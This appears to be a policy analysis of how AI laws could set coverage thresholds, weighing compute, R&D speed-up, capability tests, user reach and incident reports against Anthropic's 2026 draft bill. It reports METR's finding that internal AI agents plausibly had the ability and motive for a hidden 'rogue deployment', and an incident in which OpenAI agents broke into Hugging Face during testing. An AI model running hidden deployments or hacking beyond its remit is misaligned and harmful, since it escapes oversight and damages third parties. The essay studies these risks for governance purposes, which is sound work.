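Anthropic has a threshold for overall progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI and not from extra compute.

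The threshold proved hard to apply. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

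A law would also have to specify whether it means a speed-up in researchers' productivity or in the overall pace of research. Cotra estimates that researchers have to be four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace, if their work and experimental compute matter equally. She thinks the current figure may be about ten, and Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. The same company could therefore truthfully report a twofold or a twelvefold speed-up.

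The company holds nearly all the evidence and can keep it from the public, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment showed. A speed-up reveals drift at the company that reports it, but not what its models can do, since a developer with weak models could speed up threefold and still be behind. Nor would a company's speed-up reveal anything about a small group elsewhere that finds a cheap new method.

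### Tests for specific dangerous abilities

Capability tests measure the danger directly by checking whether a model can hack a network, help make a biological weapon or act on its own. For the models and abilities that testers examine, these tests still work under drift, omission and break. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have voluntary frameworks that call for stronger security and limits on deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

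Hacking is the easiest of the three to test because an attack either works or fails, but the result depends on how much compute testers allow. In AISI's experiments, a higher token limit raised the length of tasks the best models could complete from 2 hours to 14, so a rule with an eight-hour threshold would cover the same model only when it was tested at the higher limit.

For biology, testers have to use stand-ins, such as written questions or supervised work with harmless materials. Autonomy depends on a model's surroundings as well as its skills. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR needed access to the companies' internal models and information on how they used them, so an outsider with only the public versions couldn't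 have reached the same conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them, because a company that never ran a biology test would have no result to bring it under the law. Dangerous abilities may also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to assess.

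Tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes compute rather than tests as the main trigger, with broad capability tests used to adjust the threshold over time. This makes sense if unknown dangers appear first in models trained with a lot of compute, but the argument is weaker now that some frontier models have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

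### The EU's attempt at a capability test

Regulators applying the EU's AI Act need a way to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published a set of studies by outside experts on such questions in 2025. The studies don't represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining up to six public benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They combine the scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores that captures most of the variation between models. An earlier study found that three such mixes explained 97 percent of the variation. Under their proposal, a model has high-impact capabilities if its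 combined score reaches that of a reference model. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, but a regulator could choose another model.

To save money, testing would stop once a model did badly on one benchmark. This suits weak general models, but a specialist hacking model could fail the science questions and never be tested on programming.

The reference model also goes out of date. GPT-4o scored 50 percent on the hardest MATH problems, while the best models with 13 billion parameters now score above 90 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. They also suggest using private benchmarks to avoid contamination and taking measures against companies that deliberately underperform.

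*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier system as one whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. On Epoch AI's index, where the record is 174 and has risen by about 17 points a year, the threshold would be about 157. The threshold rises automatically as the best models improve, which keeps the rule from covering more and more old models. But the rule would also stop covering a model that could still help someone build a weapon.

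### Reach

The EU can also consider how widely people use a model. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Because the presumption depends on availability rather than use, a model on a large cloud service could probably reach that number on its first day.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting the people who use each model. Every month, companies that offer a model would report how many users sent it more than a set number of requests. For services without registration, they would count IP addresses instead. Only companies with at least a few thousand users would have to report, and reach would matter once a model had millions of users.

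Users are harder to count when they reach a model through another company's app. If 400,000 people use the app, the model's provider sees only one customer. Under the proposal, the app company would report its 400,000 users, and the regulator would add up both reports. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

Public figures can't replace these reports. Downloads don't show how many people use a model in a given month or how many of them are in the EU, and people who answer surveys often don't know which version they use. A company could also get around a reporting system by releasing several slightly different versions and keeping each one below the threshold, unless the regulator counted them together.

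Reach covers a different kind of risk from the other measures. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with political, racial or cultural bias that slowly influences millions of people. They think this is less severe than the harm a frontier model could cause, but that it is almost certainly already happening. A model doesn't need to be advanced to cause it, so the measure still works when capability stops tracking training compute.

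The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of hacking or biological weapons. A single user can be enough to cause harm, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Whether the developer has published the weights matters more. Publication is known to everyone on the day of release, and the developer can't undo it. People who run the model on their own computers don't appear in any provider's user count.

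### Reported incidents

Incident reports can reveal a dangerous model regardless of its training compute or developer, so they are a useful backstop for models that every other measure misses. But they arrive after something has gone wrong.

The number of incident reports is a bad way to compare companies. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious incidents in testing, and one notices and reports 80 of them while the other notices and reports 20. The more careful company looks four times as dangerous. If reports led to heavier duties, companies would have a reason to monitor less.

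*Comprehension Audits* describes a partial remedy, in which a company measures how long it took to discover its past defects, grouped by severity. An auditor could also plant harmless test incidents and see how many the company catches. A company that reported 20 incidents and caught a fifth of the planted ones probably had about 100 in total.

Developers hold most of the information about incidents in their own testing, and outsiders usually learn of an incident only when it affects them. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of withholding such details. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. A single well-documented break-in is more informative about a developer than a long list of minor faults.

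### How the measures compare

The second column shows whether each measure still reveals a rise in capability when the cause is drift, omission or a break.

| Measure | Tracks capability despite decoupling | When it is known | Comparable between companies | Who can check it | Costly to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Before training | Mostly | Cloud providers, roughly | Yes, with a given method |
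| Pretraining loss | Only gains from pretraining | During pretraining | Only on shared text, per byte | Anyone with the base model | No |
| Capability index | Yes, for abilities its benchmarks cover | After training | Yes on public tests | Anyone, for released models | No |
| R&D spending | Drift and omission, at large developers | When the company sets its budget | Yes, with the same accounting rules | Financial auditors | Mostly, since courts can combine subsidiaries |
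| Revenue | No | After each quarter | Yes | Financial auditors | Mostly |
| R&D compute | Drift and omission, at large developers | Within weeks, from logs | Yes, with agreed conversions between chips | Auditors with access to the logs | Only if auditors can find outside compute |
| AI research speed-up | Drift, at the developer studied | Months later | No | Auditors inside the company | No |
| Dangerous-ability tests | Yes, for the models and abilities tested | After training | Yes, with the same tests and token limits | Anyone for released models, auditors for internal ones | No |
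| Reach | No | After release | Yes, with the same definition of a user | Regulators, from providers' reports | Partly, since companies can split versions |
| Reported incidents | Yes, but only after something goes wrong | After the incident | No, careful companies find more | Victims and investigators, for some incidents | No |

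## Writing a rule that keeps working

None of these measures is both available before training starts and reliable under every form of decoupling, so a lasting rule has to combine several. The drafter has to choose a first filter, set its threshold, decide what else can bring a company under the rule, specify who can correct mistakes and schedule a review. In autumn 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that covers most of these choices, and the arguments over it help show how each can go wrong.

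### Keep compute as the first filter, or drop it

The main argument for keeping a compute threshold is that the alternatives are worse first filters. Transformer argues that user numbers, demonstrated impact and R&D spending all track a model's performance less well than compute does, and that regulators can measure many of them only after release. The second point is right about users and impact but wrong about R&D budgets, which companies set in advance.

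Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a compute threshold rewards developers for using less compute. Most developers already want to use less because compute is expensive, but a threshold gives them another reason to stop just below it. By the 2020 scaling law, trimming a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations raises the model's loss by only about half a percent, so a developer could avoid any heavy duties the threshold brings while giving up little performance.

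The drafter can reduce this problem by setting the threshold well below the compute at which danger is likely. A developer who trains with a tenth of the compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a loss about 12 percent higher, which is a real sacrifice. A low threshold catches more harmless models, so crossing it should trigger a test first, not the full set of duties.

Some duties don't need a filter. A law can require every developer to report serious incidents, because a company that has none in a given year has nothing to report. Compute isn't a useful filter for specialized biological models, where the trigger has to be the training data or what the model does.

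### Fix the number, tie it to the largest run, or index it

A fixed threshold is easy to plan around, and every statute now in force uses one. But it covers more models each year. In April 2025 about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning expect 165 by the end of 2028. The number of models added each year also grows, so a regulator with a fixed staff falls further behind.

They also tested a relative line, which moves with the largest training run so far:

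**relative line = largest run to date ÷ 10**

A rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. The count stays steady because it depends on how concentrated the industry's compute is, not on the total. Suppose the largest run takes 20 percent of the year's training compute, and all the runs within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, take 90 percent, as they did in 2023. That leaves 70 percent for the smaller runs in this group. If those average a third of the largest run's size, there are 10 or 11 of them, whether the industry's total is 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

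That steadiness makes it easier for a regulator to plan hiring, but the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which companies don't publish. If one of Anthropic's largest models were the largest run, Vladimir Nesov's two estimates for that class would put the threshold at either 1.3 × 10^26 or 3 × 10^25, and the revised estimate for the Opus 4 models would put it between the two. One company's very large run could also exempt all its rivals at once, and if that company is in another country, the regulator may be unable to check the run's size.

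A relative line also rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. An indexed line goes the other way:

**indexed line = starting line ÷ g^t**

As before, g is the yearly fall in the compute needed. In the table, all three lines start at 10^26 and the largest run starts at 10^27. The table assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and that g is 10.

| Type of line | Where it is after two years | What a model just below it would take to train with today's methods |
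|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^29 |
| Indexed to progress | 10^24 | 10^26 |

Only the indexed line holds the level of capability constant, but it covers more and more models as it falls, and it can't keep falling for long. A line that starts at 10^26 reaches 10^23 in three years if it falls tenfold a year, and in just under four if it falls sixfold a year. Below 10^23, almost every model it covers is harmless.

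California considered another kind of indexing in 2024. Under an early text of SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations was still covered if its developer could expect it to match the performance of a 2024 model above 10^26, according to *Thoughts on SB 1047*. This rule doesn't require an estimate of g, but developers have to predict a model's performance before training it, and two honest developers could reach different conclusions by choosing different benchmarks.

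Transformer's article left open whether thresholds should rise to stay on the frontier or fall because smaller models gain dangerous abilities over time. The answer depends on what the rule is for. A rule meant to spot new dangers early can raise its threshold to keep up with the largest training runs. A rule meant to stop a known ability from spreading has to lower its threshold over time, and once that threshold nears 10^23, tests of the ability itself have to replace it. A single law can contain both thresholds, as long as the falling one triggers only light duties.

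### Add a second trigger

Adding a second trigger to a rule makes it cover fewer companies if they must meet both tests, and more if meeting either one is enough.

Anthropic has narrowed the set of developers it proposes to regulate. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies this would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* discussed a revenue cutoff of around $100 million.

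The draft bill is a looser version of this. It was last edited on September 29, and Politico published it on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the document never names Anthropic, but TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said it represents the framework's proposals. Under the draft, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations is a "frontier developer", and a $500 million revenue test separates these developers into two tiers. Company size therefore affects how much a developer has to do, whereas in the framework it decided whether the developer was covered at all.

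David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the 10^25 FLOP threshold the day after the leak. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he added on November 30 that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models, and that the costs would fall most heavily on smaller firms.

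On compute alone, Sacks is right about the direction. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 run costs around $7 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the forecasts show the number of models above 10^25 growing quickly.

His comparison with 10^27 is much weaker, because he measures the frontier by the very largest runs. A threshold near 10^27 would have missed the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. A better fix for his complaint is to keep the low threshold and put the company test back where the framework had it, so that a start-up under both financial limits has no obligations.

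Sacks has also accused Anthropic of seeking rules that entrench it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered that charge in August, saying the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Whatever Anthropic's motive, a size test works against entrenchment because only incumbents carry the duties.

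Investors also like size tests because they spare start-ups with limited resources, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. But a size test misses a small company with a dangerous model, and algorithmic progress makes such a company more likely every year. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

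With a widening trigger, a bad result on a named test would be enough by itself to bring a model under the rule. The trigger should apply only after training, and the rule should specify the test, the score and the token limit in advance. Otherwise, as with the SB 1047 clause, a developer can't tell whether the law applies. The rule should also require developers to run the test, because a company could otherwise miss a dangerous ability by not looking for it.

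### Let an authority designate or exempt

Designation, the power to apply a rule to a model that doesn't meet its numerical thresholds, is the only one of these tools that regulators can use to respond to something nobody predicted. The EU has this power, but the American states don't.

The leaked draft, by contrast, would make the Commerce Department the regulator but never let it set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53, so only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's own framework is better on this point because it calls for an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year and allows agency rulemaking.

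Copying thresholds from existing law has made the rigidity worse. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Those figures come from California law, where nearly the same wording helped keep the Hugging Face hack from being reportable. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, has said that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" of this kind (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

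The argument against designation is that officials can abuse it. An administration could designate the models of a company it dislikes but not those of a company it favors. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that wants protection after a capricious executive branch targeted it. The risk of abuse is a serious reason to limit the power rather than omit it.

Anthropic's framework suggests limits on an agency's power to block models, and they would fit designation just as well:

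- The agency can act only on grounds listed in the law, not on its own general sense of risk.
- It has to treat models of equivalent capability alike.
- The developer can challenge the decision in court on a fast schedule.

A rule can also exempt models that exceed the compute threshold. One version of SB 1047 had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer decide for itself that its model couldn't cause massive harm and file paperwork explaining why. This is cheap and quick, but the company with the most to gain makes the decision, and a mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The EU's approach is safer because the provider makes its case and the Commission decides. An exemption should also lapse if the developer gives the model much more reinforcement learning or new tools, since either can change what the model can do.

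Both powers need an agency with enough expert staff to use them. Without such staff, an agency would mostly designate models that were already in the news. A discussion draft known as the Great American AI Act would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and put it in charge of the transparency and independent verification schemes, according to LawAI, which studies law and AI.

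### Set a review date and say who supplies the data

Anthropic's yearly review is about the longest interval that makes sense, because at the planning rate of tenfold a year, a threshold is already off by a factor of ten at its first review.

Reviews fail mostly because nobody acts on them. The EU has had the power to change its threshold since the AI Act became law, and it has not done so. A drafter can address this by writing a default into the statute. If the agency publishes no decision by the review date, the threshold for the screening test drops tenfold, but never below 10^24. The agency then has to give reasons for keeping the old number. An agency that misses its deadline because of a budget dispute could suddenly have dozens of harmless models to deal with, so the default should lower only the screening threshold and leave the threshold for full duties unchanged.

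The law should also name events that force an early review, such as a model below the compute threshold matching a covered model on a test of dangerous abilities, or a serious incident involving a model the law doesn't cover.

None of this works without compute totals, and even the proposals that rely on compute handle them carelessly. Anthropic's framework sets a 10^25 threshold but doesn't list training compute among the required contents of risk reports or system cards. Independent evaluators would see unredacted reports but would have to keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. Keeping those details from the public is reasonable, but the law should also require the developer to give the regulator the compute total for each large model, broken down by stage and with the names of any models that supplied training data, and require the evaluator to check the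 figures.

A voluntary pact could provide the same data without waiting for a statute. President Trump's Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities relies largely on companies policing themselves, according to TechSpot. A pact that applies to whoever signs it needs no threshold, though it doesn't cover companies that refuse to sign. If the signatories agreed to keep a log of training compute that outside auditors could inspect, they would produce the data that the state laws don't require.

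### Five developers under three rules

Suppose that five developers each release a model in 2028. All the figures are invented, including the results of the dangerous-ability tests.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Company | Dangerous ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giant with a very large run | 2 × 10^27 | $40 billion AI revenue | Yes, several |
| A lab with a frontier agent model | 6 × 10^25 | $3 billion AI revenue | Yes, hacking |
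| A small firm that distilled the giant's model | 2 × 10^24 | $50 million R&D budget | Yes, hacking |
| A research group with a small hybrid system | 10^22 | 12 people, no revenue | Yes, finds software flaws |
| A lagging start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $90 million R&D budget | No |

The first rule is a fixed line at 10^26 operations. The second is Anthropic's framework, a line at 10^25 for large developers only. The third is a combined trigger with four parts:

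1. Large developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP have full duties.
2. Any other developer with a model above 10^25, or with one trained on the outputs of a model that has full duties, has to run a short set of dangerous-ability tests.
3. If a model reaches the stated score, its developer has duties for that ability only, such as securing the weights and limiting access.
4. The agency can order the tests for any other model if it gives written reasons.

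Assume that full duties cost a developer $5 million a year, the tests cost $200,000 and the single-ability duties cost $1.5 million.

| | Fixed 10^26 | 10^25, large developers only | Combined trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Agent lab | **Missed** | Caught | Caught |
| Distiller | **Missed** | **Missed** | Caught, hacking duties only |
| Hybrid group | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed**, unless the agency orders a test |
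| Lagging start-up | Not covered | Not covered | Tested and cleared |
| Miss rate | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Yearly cost to developers | $5 million | $10 million | $11.9 million |

The fixed line does worst. Its most serious mistake is to put no duties on the agent lab, which has a dangerous model and billions in revenue. The second rule covers the lab for another $5 million a year, which the lab can easily afford.

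Without the company test, a 10^25 line would also put full duties on the lagging start-up, costing it $5 million a year, or nearly 6 percent of its R&D budget, for a harmless model. This is the case that worries Sacks. Under the combined trigger, the same start-up pays only $200,000.

A relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be no better than the fixed one, because it would be 2 × 10^26 and catch only the giant. A threshold that started at 10^26 in late 2025 and fell tenfold each year would reach 10^23 by late 2028. It would catch everyone except the hybrid group, but also several hundred other models.

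The results depend on the money limits. If the agent lab had $400 million in revenue and an $800 million R&D budget, the second rule would no longer cover it. Under the combined trigger, it would still have to run the tests, and its hacking result would bring it back into scope.

The distiller is harder to catch than the table suggests, because it may not admit where its training data came from. Anthropic's framework would create channels for large developers to tell the agency when somebody extracts a model's abilities by collecting its answers. If the giant spots the distiller doing this and reports it, the agency can order a test under the fourth part of the rule. A developer that distills its own model wouldn't trigger such a report, so the regulator would have to depend on the compute records. The duties will also be a burden for the distiller, since $1.7 million is over 3 percent of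 its R&D budget, and some small firms would cite that cost as a reason to move abroad.

None of the three rules reliably finds the hybrid group. Testing every model above 10^23 FLOP would have meant at least 324 tests by 2025, or about $65 million at these prices, and the group's system would still fall ten times below that threshold. The system is most likely to be noticed through a published paper, a tip or an incident. The second half of Anthropic's framework is aimed at cases like this one. It covers making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from "wherever the capability originates". If the group's system can find flaws in widely used software, the most useful thing a government can do is help the software's owners find and patch them first.
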